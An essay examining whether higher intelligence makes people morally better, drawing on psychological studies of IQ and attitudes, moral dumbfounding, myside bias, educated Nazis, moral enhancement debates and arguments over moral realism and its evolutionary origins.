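Two other lines of research, both British, examine people's moral opinions rather than their responses to dilemmas. In *Bright Children Become Enlightened Adults*, Deary, Batty and Gale (2008) studied a representative sample of 7,070 people born in 1970 who had taken intelligence tests at age ten and answered questions about their social attitudes at thirty. People who opposed racism also tended to support working mothers, hold socially liberal views and trust the democratic system, and the researchers treated these as signs of one underlying trait. Higher intelligence at ten was strongly associated with this trait at thirty, in both men and women. Educational qualifications partly mediated the association, but the social class of people's jobs did not.

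These attitudes do not always go together. Schoon (2010), in *Social status, cognitive ability, and educational attainment*, studied 8,804 British people born in 1958. Opposition to racism, social liberalism and support for gender equality again went together, but trust in politics was largely separate, which makes it harder to treat all these attitudes as a single quality called enlightenment.

More recent research seems to point the other way. *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds* (Dolan, 2025) describes two studies of British adults that Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates published in the journal *Intelligence* in 2025. They asked participants how strongly they endorsed six kinds of moral value: care, equality, proportionality (people getting what they deserve), loyalty, authority and purity. They also tested participants' verbal, numerical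 and abstract reasoning. In the first study, 802 people filled in the moral questionnaire and 463 of them returned for the reasoning tests. The second study had 857 people, and the researchers registered their predictions in advance. In both studies, people who scored higher on the reasoning tests endorsed all six values less strongly. The associations were modest but almost the same in the two samples.

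Each finding can be read as evidence that intelligence made people morally better or that it made them worse, so the two don't establish that it made the first group better and the second worse.

Someone who thinks prejudice survives mainly because people do not examine it will see the 2008 result as moral progress: brighter children grew up to question what their grandparents took for granted, and came to see that race does not affect how much a person matters. A traditionalist can accept the same data but regret most of the change. Traditionalists think customs about family and authority contain lessons that no individual could work out alone, and that clever people are especially likely to discard them because they overrate their own reasoning. Holding this view does not require defending racism, which was only one of the subjects the study combined.

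The 2025 result seems to show that intelligent people care less about right and wrong. Yet societies have used appeals to purity and authority to justify persecuting gay people and keeping women at home, so weaker attachment to these values might be an improvement. Kohlberg would have agreed in part, since loyalty and respect for authority belong to his middle stages. Weaker concern for people who suffer is harder to defend. A defender could say only that thoughtful people hesitate to agree strongly with any general statement because they can think of exceptions.

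That defence has some merit. People rate the questionnaire's statements, and agreeing always counts as endorsing the value. People with less education or ability tend to agree more often with statements regardless of their content. This could produce a small negative correlation between intelligence and all six values, even if intelligent people cared about them just as much. Also, one of the statements about equality is that the world would be better if everyone made the same amount of money. A person can reject that and still firmly oppose racism, so the two British findings may be compatible.

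Part of the result reverses with a different questionnaire. PsyPost reports a study in which people with higher general intelligence put more emphasis on benevolence and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) and less on tradition, security and conformity. Researchers often score such surveys by how much a person favours one value over the others, so someone who agrees less with everything could still rank kindness near the top. In this study, the links with benevolence and universalism came entirely from the part of intelligence that consists of acquired knowledge, rather than from quickness at solving new problems.

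*Intelligence predicts progressive views, but only after college* (Petrova, 2026) reports newer research finding that the link between childhood intelligence and progressive attitudes depends heavily on whether people go to college, and that the change in attitudes happens in their twenties. College may give able people the information and practice in argument they need to improve their views, or able people may just be quicker to pick up the opinions of those around them. In the early twentieth century, many highly educated people supported eugenics, and a bright student at a good university would have been more likely than a farm labourer to come across it and be persuaded.

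### Marking without an answer key

Every study that claims to find better moral judgement needs a standard for what is better, and most of these standards assume an answer to a disputed question. Rest and colleagues openly say that postconventional thinking is morally more advanced, not merely more common among older people. Their definition covers most modern moral philosophies but excludes Nietzsche, expressivists such as Charles Stevenson, and religious believers who hold that God's will is not open to scrutiny. If one of those excluded views is correct, people lose marks for holding a correct view.

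Psychologists could ask experts to set the answers instead. Two of Rest's colleagues, Muriel Bebeau and Stephen Thoma, wrote tests for dental students in which specialists in dental ethics decided which choices were acceptable. Such tests work well enough for teaching students their profession's standards, but the standards may be wrong. In a survey of doctors at a Chicago hospital in 1961, about 90 per cent preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. A medical student who insisted on telling them would have failed a test marked by those doctors, though by the end of the 1970s nearly all American doctors would have agreed with her.

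Fair and Fasko suggest a less controversial starting point in the work of the American philosopher Bernard Gert. He thought that all rational people would want everyone to follow certain rules, such as not to kill, cause pain, deceive or break promises. A person may break a rule only if she would be willing to let everyone know that they may break it in the same circumstances. But Fair and Fasko think that most people of normal ability can learn the rules easily, so a test of the rules alone would not separate clever adults from the rest. Beißert and Hasselhorn had this problem with children, because all the children in their study gave the same verdict on every story. Gert also allows that rational people can disagree about when to break a rule, and when they do, his standard does not give a single right answer.

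It is generally hard to test whether more intelligent people judge moral questions better. Researchers usually learn little about the effect of high intelligence from a question that nearly everyone answers the same way, but when a question is hard enough to divide able people, there is usually no agreed answer to mark them by. Mathematicians don't have this problem because they can prove a hard result and then set it as an exam question.

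Psychologists could instead try to measure how consistently people judge, which doesn't require deciding which verdicts are right. A woman who says that stealing is always wrong and that Heinz should steal has made at least one mistake, and we can know this without knowing which. But Rest and colleagues found that people who relied mainly on one way of thinking about morality judged more easily and more consistently, whichever way it was. This was true both of people who relied on existing rules and of people who relied on postconventional ideals, though the two groups tended to take opposite sides on abortion and gay rights. Consistency can also lead people away from the truth, as it would have if Huckleberry Finn had followed his principles and handed Jim over.

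Impartiality goes further, because it rules out making exceptions for oneself. A researcher could ask half the participants whether a manager may read an employee's messages, and the other half whether an employee may read a manager's, and then check whether the managers among them gave answers that favored managers. Nearly every moral theory condemns this bias, but people disagree about how far impartiality should extend. Rest and colleagues point out that we praise judges and officials for impartiality but friends and parents for loyalty. Many people think a mother is right to be partial and save her own child before two strangers. Impartiality also does not settle whether animals or future people count morally.

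The least controversial standard for moral judgment is probably resistance to irrelevant features. If someone approves of a vaccine programme when she hears that it will save 200 people out of 600, but rejects it when she hears that 400 will die, the wording has swayed her. The order in which she hears two cases should not matter either. A psychologist can detect such mistakes without taking a side on vaccines. The standard is harder to apply when people disagree about which features are irrelevant, such as whether a rescuer has to push the victim or pull a lever. Someone could also meet the standard without judging well, by answering "it's fine" to every question.

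These standards can therefore show that someone judges badly, but meeting them does not prove that she judges well. They are still useful, because if more intelligent people contradicted themselves less, favoured themselves less and were less swayed by wording, they would avoid some errors that almost everyone recognises as errors. The Defining Issues Test and the surveys of attitudes do not directly measure whether they do.

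Another approach is to look at questions that people used to dispute and have now mostly settled. The 1970 cohort comes close to this on race. Almost all moral philosophers now accept that racism is wrong, and it usually involves false beliefs about other people, so the children with higher scores seem to have grown up to judge better on this question. This is the best evidence in these studies that intelligence improves moral verdicts. However, it covers one subject in one country, and it may show mainly that intelligent people had fewer false factual beliefs. The people who decide that a question is settled are also mostly graduates, and they may be judging other intelligent graduates by opinions they all picked up at university.

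## Does reasoning power correct moral error or defend it?

Skill in argument can help people correct a moral error or defend it, so whether intelligence improves moral judgments depends partly on what people use their reasoning for. For example, a student who arrived at university in the 1920s as a supporter of eugenics could have used what she learned there to find out what was wrong with eugenics or to defend it more skilfully.

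### Lawyers and judges

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt thinks people mostly use moral reasoning to defend verdicts they have already reached. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), he argues that a moral verdict usually comes to mind suddenly and without effort. People start to reason only afterwards, when they have to justify the verdict to someone else, and they then reason like a lawyer building a case rather than a judge looking for the truth. If he is right, more intelligent people reach most of their moral verdicts in the same way as everyone else and are just better at explaining them.

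In Haidt's best-known example, a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, have sex while on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards, but decide not to do it again. Most people say at once that this was wrong. They mention inbreeding, then remember the contraception. They say the pair will suffer emotionally, although the story rules this out. Many end up saying they can't explain why it is wrong but just know that it is. Haidt calls this moral dumbfounding. He reasons that if people's arguments had produced their verdict, they should have given it up when the arguments failed.

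Royzman, Kim and Leeman (*The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, 2015) suspected that people did have reasons but that the interviewer had discouraged them from mentioning them. They asked 24 students how believable it was that the sex would not damage the siblings' relationship, and the average answer was 25 on a 0–100 scale. They then ran a version of Haidt's interview with 28 other students, and 21 condemned the siblings. Fifteen of the 21 agreed at some point that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong, yet all 21 still expected the sex to have bad consequences. When the researchers pointed this out, most of those they asked said they had felt pressured or had thought they were supposed to assume that nobody was harmed.

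In a third study of 53 students, only 14 accepted that the siblings had done no harm and also thought that harmless acts could not be wrong. Just one of those 14 condemned the siblings and still did so after the researchers showed him the inconsistency.

Other researchers find dumbfounding more often. In *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2017), 20 per cent of a college sample and 16 per cent of an online sample chose an answer admitting that they had no reason for their verdict. *Reasons or rationalizations* adds that endorsing a reason someone else has supplied does not show that it produced the verdict. The evidence would be stronger if people could state the reason themselves and applied it consistently to other cases, and few people did this with harm. Dumbfounding therefore seems to be real but much less common than Haidt's original study suggested. In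 that study, 68 per cent of the 31 students still refused to approve of what the siblings had done by the end of the interview.

In a follow-up that Butterfill quotes in *Moral Dumbfounding*, Haidt and Fredrik Bjorklund gave half their subjects a distracting task during the interview. The distracted subjects were dumbfounded more often, but their verdicts were no different. This also supports Haidt, since it is what we would expect if people need to concentrate to find reasons but not to reach a verdict.

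Even so, reasoning may have shaped the verdict earlier. In *Is the Emotional Dog Wagging Its Rational Tail, or Chasing It?*, Fine argues that judgements people once reached by reasoning can become automatic with practice. Someone who gave up meat at twenty after reading about farms may feel immediate disgust at a butcher's window at forty and struggle to say why, even though the disgust came from her earlier reasoning.

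Haidt allows that people can reason their way to a verdict against their first feeling, mainly when the feeling is weak and their "processing capacity is high", and that philosophers may do it more than most. He also allows that people can change their minds by imagining themselves in someone else's position. But he thinks reasoning mostly changes minds through conversation, when one person gets another to see a case differently. His theory describes how people reach verdicts and does not imply that the verdicts are wrong. The porter's immediate reaction to the locked cold store was correct, and most people's reactions to it presumably were too.

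### Clever people and their own side

In the 1980s, the psychologist David Perkins asked people to list arguments about disputed issues. More intelligent people thought of more arguments, but intelligence had much less to do with how many they found against their own position. This is some evidence against the idea that intelligence helps people overrule their first reaction, since that should make them better at seeing both sides of a question.

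Psychologists call the tendency to favour one's own position myside bias. Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak reviewed the research on it in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (2013) and concluded that the size of the bias has very little to do with intelligence. In one of their experiments, American students read that a German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. About 78 per cent thought the United States should ban it. Other students read that the car was a Ford Explorer and that Germany was thinking of banning it, and only 51 per cent thought Germany should. The more intelligent half of the students showed the bias just as strongly as the rest.

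The same researchers also looked at 15 beliefs that suited the people who held them. For example, smokers were less likely than other students to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful. The more intelligent students did not show less bias on any of the 15.

Intelligence does help people set their opinions aside when they know they should, but it doesn't make them quicker to notice when they should. In another type of task, people are told to assume that everything that is smoked is good for the health, and asked whether it follows that cigarettes are. The right answer is yes, and more intelligent people are better at giving it.

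Impartiality and resistance to irrelevant wording are two of the least disputed standards of moral judgement, and the car experiment is a fair test of the first. On wording, the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* reports that framing effects, like the one with the vaccine programme, are also largely independent of intelligence when each person sees only one version. People who see both versions can notice that they are the same. Nearly all this research used university students, who differ less in intelligence than the population does, so it may miss a benefit of intelligence that would appear across a wider range of people. But it provides no evidence that the most intelligent students avoid these errors.

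Dan Kahan, a professor at Yale Law School, and his colleagues reported something worse, that ability can increase bias. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, gave 1,111 American adults a test of numeracy, which is skill and care in using numbers. The participants then had to interpret the results of an invented experiment. In one version it concerned a skin cream:

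| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

About 75 per cent of the people who used the cream got better, compared with 84 per cent of those who did not. Many people miss this and conclude that the cream works because 223 is the biggest number. As expected, people with higher numeracy were much more likely to get this right.

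Other participants saw the same numbers in a table showing whether crime had gone up or down in cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. Their answers now depended on their politics. The most numerate people were about 45 percentage points more likely to find the right answer when it fit their politics than when it didn't. Among the least numerate, the gap was about 25 points.

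Kahan and colleagues think that this is sensible behaviour for each individual. One voter's opinion on handguns has almost no effect on crime, but holding the wrong one could cost him his friends. A numerate person can use his skill to keep the opinion that his friends expect, which is instrumental intelligence in the service of belonging. (They stress that few subjects cause this trouble. American conservatives and liberals do not disagree about antibiotics, for instance.)

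The result has not held up well. A preregistered 2021 replication by Emil Persson and colleagues did not find that bias increased with numeracy. In 2023, Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association between the two in a large representative American sample. Some of the original gap can also be explained without assuming that numeracy increases bias. People who cannot do the sum tend to follow the misleading big number whichever side it favours, so their politics affects their answers less. And someone who has read several studies showing that gun bans work has good reason to check a table that seems to show the opposite. The claim that cleverness makes people more biased is therefore doubtful, but the failed replications do not suggest that it makes them less biased either.

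### Professors of ethics

Professional philosophers should be the best candidates for Haidt's exception, since they are mostly clever and are trained to argue against themselves. In 2012, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman compared more than 300 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy to larger groups of other academics and of people outside universities. Participants judged pairs of dilemmas in different orders. In one pair, a runaway train will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one or pushes a man in front of it.

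People who considered the push first were more likely to judge the two acts alike, apparently because they had just condemned one killing and did not want to approve another. The order affected philosophers about as much as it affected everyone else. Philosophers who had seen the diversion first were also more inclined afterwards to accept the doctrine of double effect, under which it can be permissible to cause a death as a side effect when it would be wrong to cause it as a means. Some of them seem to have chosen a principle to fit verdicts that depended partly on the order of the cases.

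In 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether philosophers were answering too quickly by making some participants wait and asking them to think about other ways of describing the case. This did not reduce the effect of order, or of wording in a problem like the vaccine example. Philosophers who said they were experts on these very issues, or that they had held a stable opinion beforehand, did no better. Many people have no firm view on these artificial cases, so the results do not show that philosophers' considered opinions about issues such as torture are as easily swayed. But they do suggest that training in argument does not remove even simple mistakes.

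Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust studied behaviour in a 2014 paper. They surveyed 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other subjects about things like voting, giving to charity, keeping in touch with their mothers and answering students' emails. They checked some of the answers against voting records and against responses to emails that appeared to come from students. Ethicists did not behave clearly better than the other two groups on any of the issues.

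Sixty per cent of the ethicists thought that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45 per cent of the other philosophers and 19 per cent of the other professors. But 37 per cent of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33 per cent of the other philosophers and 45 per cent of the other professors, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance. Studying ethics is therefore associated with different moral judgments about eating meat, even without a clear difference in behaviour. The ethicists may have found the arguments against eating meat convincing, or people who worry about animals may be more likely to become ethicists.

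A later experiment suggests that the arguments themselves have some effect. Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,143 students to read about and discuss either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of charity. Afterwards, 43 per cent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was wrong, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group. Receipts from campus restaurants showed that the share of the meat group's larger purchases that contained meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent, while the charity group's stayed at 52. The students had probably eaten meat all their lives and had an obvious interest in excusing it, yet an article and a fifty-minute discussion changed some of their minds. This is hard to explain if reasoning only defends what people already think.

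### The escalator and the IQ test

Peter Singer had argued long before that reasoning changes whole societies in this way. *The Expanding Circle* (1981) compares starting to reason to stepping onto an escalator, because we cannot know in advance where it will take us. Suppose a man in a small tribe has to defend taking a larger share of the meat. "Because I want it" will not persuade the others, so he has to give a reason they could accept, such as that he did more of the hunting. He has now admitted that the same reason would count in someone else's favour. Once people argue like this inside the tribe, someone can ask why the same reasoning should not also apply to the tribe across the river, and eventually to animals. People who start reasoning for selfish purposes may therefore reach conclusions they did not intend.

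In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker proposed that a growing habit of abstract thought made it easier for people to imagine being in someone else's place, and so helped to reduce violence and prejudice. He connected this habit with rising scores on intelligence tests. Average scores rose by about three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, so a typical person of 1910 would score about 70 by today's standards. The biggest gains were on questions that require abstract thought, such as what a dog and a rabbit have in common.

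James Flynn, the political scientist after whom the rise is named, and his brother once asked their father, born in 1885, how he would feel if he woke up black. He replied that it was the stupidest thing they had ever said, since nobody had ever woken up black. Because he would not consider the imaginary case, he could not use it to test his principles. People of his time had little practice in this kind of thinking, so his answer does not mean that he was stupid, just as a score of 70 would not mean that most people in 1910 had an intellectual disability. This suggests that schooling mattered more than any change in natural ability.

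The timing fits Pinker's proposal only in part. Britain banned the slave trade in 1807 and abolished slavery in most of its empire in the 1830s, long before IQ tests existed. Pinker gives other explanations for these earlier reforms, including the spread of reading. The rise in scores also did not prevent the two world wars. In Norway, conscripts' scores stopped rising with men born in the mid-1970s and then fell, but the country still legalized same-sex marriage in 2009. Moral progress can therefore begin without rising scores and continue when they fall. Abstract thinking may still have played a part, since reforms may follow decades after the change in thinking that made them possible.

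Social movements are an obvious rival cause. The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has argued that slaveholders' power distorted their moral reasoning, and that arguments alone were not enough to change it. Enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue rose up in 1791 and won their freedom by force. Hundreds of thousands of Britons signed petitions against the slave trade in 1792, and a large revolt in Jamaica in 1831 helped persuade Parliament that slavery could not last. Singer could reply that the arguments had convinced the petitioners, and perhaps they had, but enslaved people hardly needed more abstract reasoning to know that slavery was wrong.

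Meanwhile, educated people were defending slavery. Thomas Dew, a professor at Jefferson's old college in Virginia, wrote a long and learned defence of it in 1832, with evidence from the Bible, ancient history and economics. The college later made him its president.

A defender of the escalator may say that such people were misinformed. Aristotle thought that some foreigners were natural slaves who were better off with masters, and on this view he would have changed his mind if he had known the facts. Smyth (2019), in *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*, doubts such explanations. He points out that people often cite a fact to support a view they hold on other grounds. Most supporters of the death penalty say that it deters murder, but he thinks few would change sides if they learned that it did not. Some claims that sound factual are also really moral claims. In the twelfth century,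 the French abbot Peter the Venerable wrote that he doubted whether a Jew could be really human. But he was addressing Jews and demanding that they accept an argument, so he cannot have thought them unable to reason.

Smyth relies partly on Haidt's research, which is weaker than it once looked, and he offers no direct evidence about what Aristotle would have thought if he had been better informed. But his objection affects how we interpret the finding that British children with higher scores at ten tended to oppose racism at thirty. If prejudice often causes the false beliefs that seem to support it, giving clever people more facts will not always make them less prejudiced.

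### The educated under Nazism

Scott Aaronson, an American computer scientist, believes that learning improves people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he credits learning with helping to abolish slavery and emancipate women. His main historical example is the Second World War. He says that the Nazis with doctorates and professorships were mostly "mediocrities" who resented their better colleagues. Those colleagues, such as the physicist Max Planck and the mathematician David Hilbert, despised Hitler's ideas. The Allies had Alan Turing, Bertrand Russell and Einstein's fellow exiles. Aaronson argues that the more moral side won partly because it attracted cleverer people. Dung, in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, restates the argument more cautiously, as some evidence that great scientists' intellectual ability helped them to see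 what was wrong with Nazism.

Stuart Armstrong, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, draws the opposite lesson from a list of brilliant people. He takes their examples as a hint that intelligence and ethics vary independently. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, he observes that Darwin was humanitarian, Newton vindictive, and the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun amoral. Philipp Lenard, a Nobel laureate in physics, became a fervent Nazi. Oswald Teichmüller, a gifted young mathematician, led a student boycott of a Jewish professor's lectures in Göttingen. Shirō Ishii ran the Japanese army unit that killed prisoners in medical experiments. These examples are only suggestive, and Armstrong's formal case for the orthogonality thesis does not depend on them.

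Lists of famous names cannot settle this. Even if great scientists were ten times less likely than other people to do evil, Armstrong could still find a handful who did. Many of the exiled scientists on Aaronson's list were Jewish or had Jewish relatives, and they needed no special insight to oppose a government that persecuted them. A fairer test would look at able people whom the Nazis did not threaten. In *Scientists under Hitler* (1977), the historian Alan Beyerchen found that most of the physicists who stayed in Germany were neither keen Nazis nor active opponents, and mainly tried to protect physics from political interference.

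Historians' findings about the educated professions count more strongly against Aaronson's view. Michael Kater found that about 45 per cent of German doctors joined the Nazi Party, a far larger share than of adults in general. In 1940 and 1941, doctors chose which disabled patients to send to the gas chambers, where the regime killed about 70,000. The Nazi student league took control of the national student union in 1931, eighteen months before Hitler became chancellor. Michael Wildt studied 221 leaders of the office that ran the Gestapo and organised much of the murder of the Jews. About two-thirds had been to university, and about a third had doctorates. More than half of the fifteen men who met at Wannsee in January 1942 to coordinate the genocide had doctorates.

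These figures count heavily against the idea that the sort of intelligence that gets someone through medical school protects him against great moral error. The doctors usually had the relevant information too, since those who filled in the forms knew what they were for. The figures do not show that intelligence made people Nazis, because doctors could take over the jobs of Jewish colleagues and the SS wanted educated men for its offices. Many of these people were able rather than brilliant, so Aaronson could still be right about the very best minds, although there are too few of them to tell.

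Some educated people did see that the persecution of Jews was wrong. In 1933, the ministry offered Otto Krayer, a pharmacologist who was not Jewish, the post of a Jewish professor it had dismissed. He refused in writing because he thought the dismissal was unjust, and the ministry then barred him from German universities. The sociologist Nechama Tec, who studied Poles who hid Jews, found that they came from every class and level of education. They were more often alike in their independence from the people around them and their long habit of helping those in need.

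### Would making people cleverer make them better?

Whether reasoning mainly corrects moral errors or defends them would matter a good deal if drugs, implants or genetic changes could raise human intelligence. John Harris, a British philosopher, thinks that making people cleverer is one of the main ways to make them morally better. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011), he argues that prejudices such as racism rest largely on false beliefs, and that education and clearer thinking are the right remedy. Good motives are also of little use to someone who cannot work out what will help, and a kind but confused minister may harm the people she is trying to help.

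Harris distrusts attempts to improve motives directly. In 2010, Molly Crockett and colleagues reported that a common antidepressant made volunteers less willing to approve of killing one person to save several. Harris and Sarah Chan objected to treating this as a moral improvement. They argued that killing one person may sometimes be right, and a drug that makes people recoil from it would then make their judgement worse. Harris also worries about freedom, since someone who has become unable to do wrong deserves little credit for doing right.

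The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, who worked together at Oxford, reply that intelligence increases people's power to do harm faster than it improves their motives. They made this case in a 2008 paper and in *Unfit for the Future* (2012). Harming people is generally easier than helping them. Anyone who can drive can kill several people in a minute, but few of us ever get the chance to save as many. Scientific progress widens this gap because it allows small groups to build weapons that only governments could once afford. Human sympathy evolved in small groups and still extends poorly to strangers.

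A calculation with invented numbers shows why a few malicious people could matter so much. Suppose each person able to make a deadly virus has a one-in-a-million chance of releasing it in a given year. If a thousand people have the ability, the yearly risk is about 0.1 per cent. If enhancement and better tools raise that number to a million, the risk is about 63 per cent. If enhancement also makes everyone half as likely to release the virus, the risk is still about 39 per cent. On these figures, enhancement could make people morally better on average and still leave the world far more dangerous.

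Harris can answer that cleverer people would also make better vaccines and catch more of the culprits. The calculation omits these benefits, and nobody knows whether they would outweigh the harm. But the research on bias gives Persson and Savulescu some support. If more intelligent students favour their own side as much as others do, raising everyone's intelligence would probably leave that bias in place and give people better means of acting on it. Harris is right that some moral errors come from false beliefs, but this only partly supports his case because, as Smyth points out, prejudice can produce those beliefs.

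Persson and Savulescu's case for their remedy is weaker. They want research into biological ways of strengthening altruism and the sense of justice, but admit that no safe and effective treatment exists. The hormone oxytocin, which prairie voles need to comfort their partners, looked promising for a while. But in experiments that Carsten De Dreu and colleagues reported in 2011, it made Dutch men favour other Dutch people over foreigners, the fault Persson and Savulescu hope to cure.

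Training might achieve some of what both sides want. Experiments by Stanovich and his colleagues suggest that intelligent people can set their own opinions aside when told that the task requires it. Courts already give jurors this instruction. A hospital committee deciding who gets the last bed could hide the patients' names, so that its members can avoid bias without having to notice it.

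## If there are moral facts, would a more intelligent mind find them?

Psychologists have only been able to study humans, who differ little in intelligence compared with the gap between any human and a superintelligence. A simple argument suggests that a superintelligence would have more moral knowledge than humans, even if more intelligent university students do not have more than their peers. More intelligent minds generally have more accurate beliefs. If moral realism is true, moral beliefs are about a set of facts, just as beliefs about geology are. So a much more intelligent mind should know much more about right and wrong, whether or not it would act on that knowledge.

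The weak point is the word "generally", because intelligence improves beliefs only when a mind has something to reason from. A genius is no better than anyone else at guessing next week's lottery numbers or what Julius Caesar ate on his fifth birthday. We therefore need to know what a more intelligent mind could reason from in ethics.

### What a better mind could improve

Hopster (2017), in *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, imagines Laura, who sees bluefin tuna on a menu and takes that as a reason to order the dish. She could be making a mistake by her own standards in several ways. She may not know that bluefin tuna is endangered. She may know this and think people shouldn't eat endangered species, but fail to connect the two when she orders. Or she may never have considered that the tuna could be a reason against the dish, because her parents always ordered it. A more intelligent Laura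 would probably know more, contradict herself less and imagine more possibilities, including how things look to other people.

None of these improvements depends on moral realism. Hopster is a constructivist who starts from each agent's own values, and he can still say that Laura has corrected a mistake. But each correction starts from something she already cares about. If she did not mind species dying out, she could learn all the facts about tuna and still order it without feeling guilty.

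A realist can also hope for direct insight into basic principles. Laura might come to see that the extinction of a species is bad in itself, or that suffering is bad whoever suffers, without deriving this from anything else she believes. Such insight requires realism, because the truth she sees must not depend on her values. It also matters most to the simple argument, because better information and logic may not correct a mistaken basic premise.

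### Why moral mistakes are hard to catch

In 1859, the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was turning faster than Newton's theory predicted, by about a hundredth of a degree per century. Some astronomers looked for an unknown planet that could be causing the difference, but they never found one. In 1915, Einstein explained the motion with a new theory of gravity. This failed prediction helped to overturn Newton's theory, which had seemed almost certain for two hundred years.

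A man who believes that the suffering of foreigners doesn't matter can still predict how foreigners will behave, what hurts them and what they will say about it. All his predictions may come true, so observation won't show him that his moral belief is wrong.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, makes the difference precise:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the belief is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

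Suppose an astronomer thinks the odds are 99 to 1 that Newton was right, and then makes an observation that is a thousand times more likely if Newton was wrong. Her odds fall to about 1 to 10. Now suppose the man is equally confident that foreigners' suffering doesn't matter. If everything he could observe is just as likely whether or not their suffering matters, his odds would stay at 99 to 1 even if he became better at calculating.

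Mathematicians seldom test their results by observation either, yet cleverer ones discover more. But they have proofs, and they mostly agree about which axioms to start from. Moral philosophers try to make up for the lack of experiments by testing principles against particular cases. If a principle implies that a surgeon may kill a healthy visitor and use his organs to save five patients, most people conclude that the principle is wrong. This test is useful, but it relies on people's verdicts about the case, so a society that saw nothing wrong with killing the visitor would keep the principle.

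Elizabeth Anderson, who argued that power distorted slaveholders' moral reasoning, thinks societies can also test moral views by living with the results. For example, defenders of slavery predicted that free people would not work without compulsion, and emancipation showed that they would. This refuted an excuse for slavery, but it would not have refuted the view that enslaved people's interests counted for nothing.

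### Street's boat

The lack of feedback would matter less if our basic moral beliefs were likely to be right in the first place. The American philosopher Sharon Street argues that on a realist view they are not. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006) starts from the claim that natural selection had an enormous influence on what people value. Animals that tended to protect their young left more descendants than animals that tended to attack them, which helps explain why people almost everywhere think they owe more to their own children than to strangers. Evolution can also explain why we think we should return favours and punish people who harm us on purpose.

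Street doesn't claim that we inherit finished moral beliefs. Selection shaped cruder inclinations, some of which we share with chimpanzees, and culture and reflection then built on them. But she thinks that different inclinations would have led to a different morality. Male lions often kill cubs that other males have fathered, and the mothers soon mate with the killers. If human beings had evolved like that, our considered views about killing children would probably be different too. (She admits that the details are speculative, but thinks the outline is secure.)

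Realists have to say how these evolutionary pressures relate to the moral facts. If there is no relation, Street says, forming moral beliefs has been like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, and we could have reached the truth only by luck. Realists could say instead that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp moral truths. Street thinks this is a poor scientific explanation. Parents who cared for their children had more surviving children, and that already explains why we care for ours. Adding that our ancestors also saw that they ought to do so explains nothing more. She concludes that realism is false, not that we have no moral knowledge.

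An obvious reply is that people can use reason to correct their natural inclinations, and have rejected many of them this way. Street agrees that reflection has changed human values a great deal. But she says that we can only test some of our values against others, together with the non-moral facts. If most of the values we started with were wrong, we have been using mistaken values to judge other mistaken values.

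If Street is right about what follows from realism, the simple argument fails. A highly intelligent mind that began with our values would make them more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. If most of them were false, it might throw out the few true ones because they did not fit with the rest.

### Does it matter where our values came from?

Derek Parfit defended moral realism in *On What Matters* (2011). He compared the sceptic to a despot who orders us to show that a clock is right without assuming anything about what time it is. We could not do it, but the clock might still be right. But Parfit accepted that if evolution had produced most of our moral beliefs, this would count strongly against them, so he tried to show that it had not. He suggested that humans evolved a general ability to respond to reasons, as cheetahs evolved speed.

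Parfit's suggestion would help the simple argument more than any other reply to Street. Our ancestors didn't need to know that there are infinitely many prime numbers, but people with a general ability to reason could work it out. If people can discover moral truths in the same way, minds that reason better should discover more of them. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argued in 2012 that impartial concern for everyone is a good candidate for such a discovery, because evolution would hardly have favoured caring about strangers as much as about one's own children. Street could answer that people reached it by extending sympathy they had already evolved, which would take consistency but no new insight.

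In a 2016 paper, the American philosopher Michael Huemer points out that over several centuries many separate societies have turned against slavery, torture and conquest and given women more rights. He thinks this happened too fast for genetic evolution to explain, and that the best explanation is that people were gradually discovering moral truths. The trend is real, but trade and wealth may have made tolerance more attractive. Societies also copy one another, and ideas travelled quickly around the world during this period, so the changes in different societies were not very independent.

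Richard Yetter Chappell thinks Parfit should not have argued about evolution at all. If evolution did not cause our moral beliefs, some other natural process did, and it would raise the same problem. This also applies to artificial minds, which would not inherit our evolved biases but would have to get their starting values from somewhere. In *Knowing What Matters*, Chappell (2012) argues that the cause of a belief is never enough to discredit it, and that we should look at the belief's content and whether there are good reasons for it.

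Street compares the realist to someone who insists, without any evidence, that he has won the New York lottery. Countless sets of values are possible, so it would be an amazing coincidence if ours were the right ones. Chappell replies that lottery tickets have equal chances because a machine draws the number at random. Moral truths aren't drawn at random, and it is reasonable to think that pain is much more likely to be bad than good.

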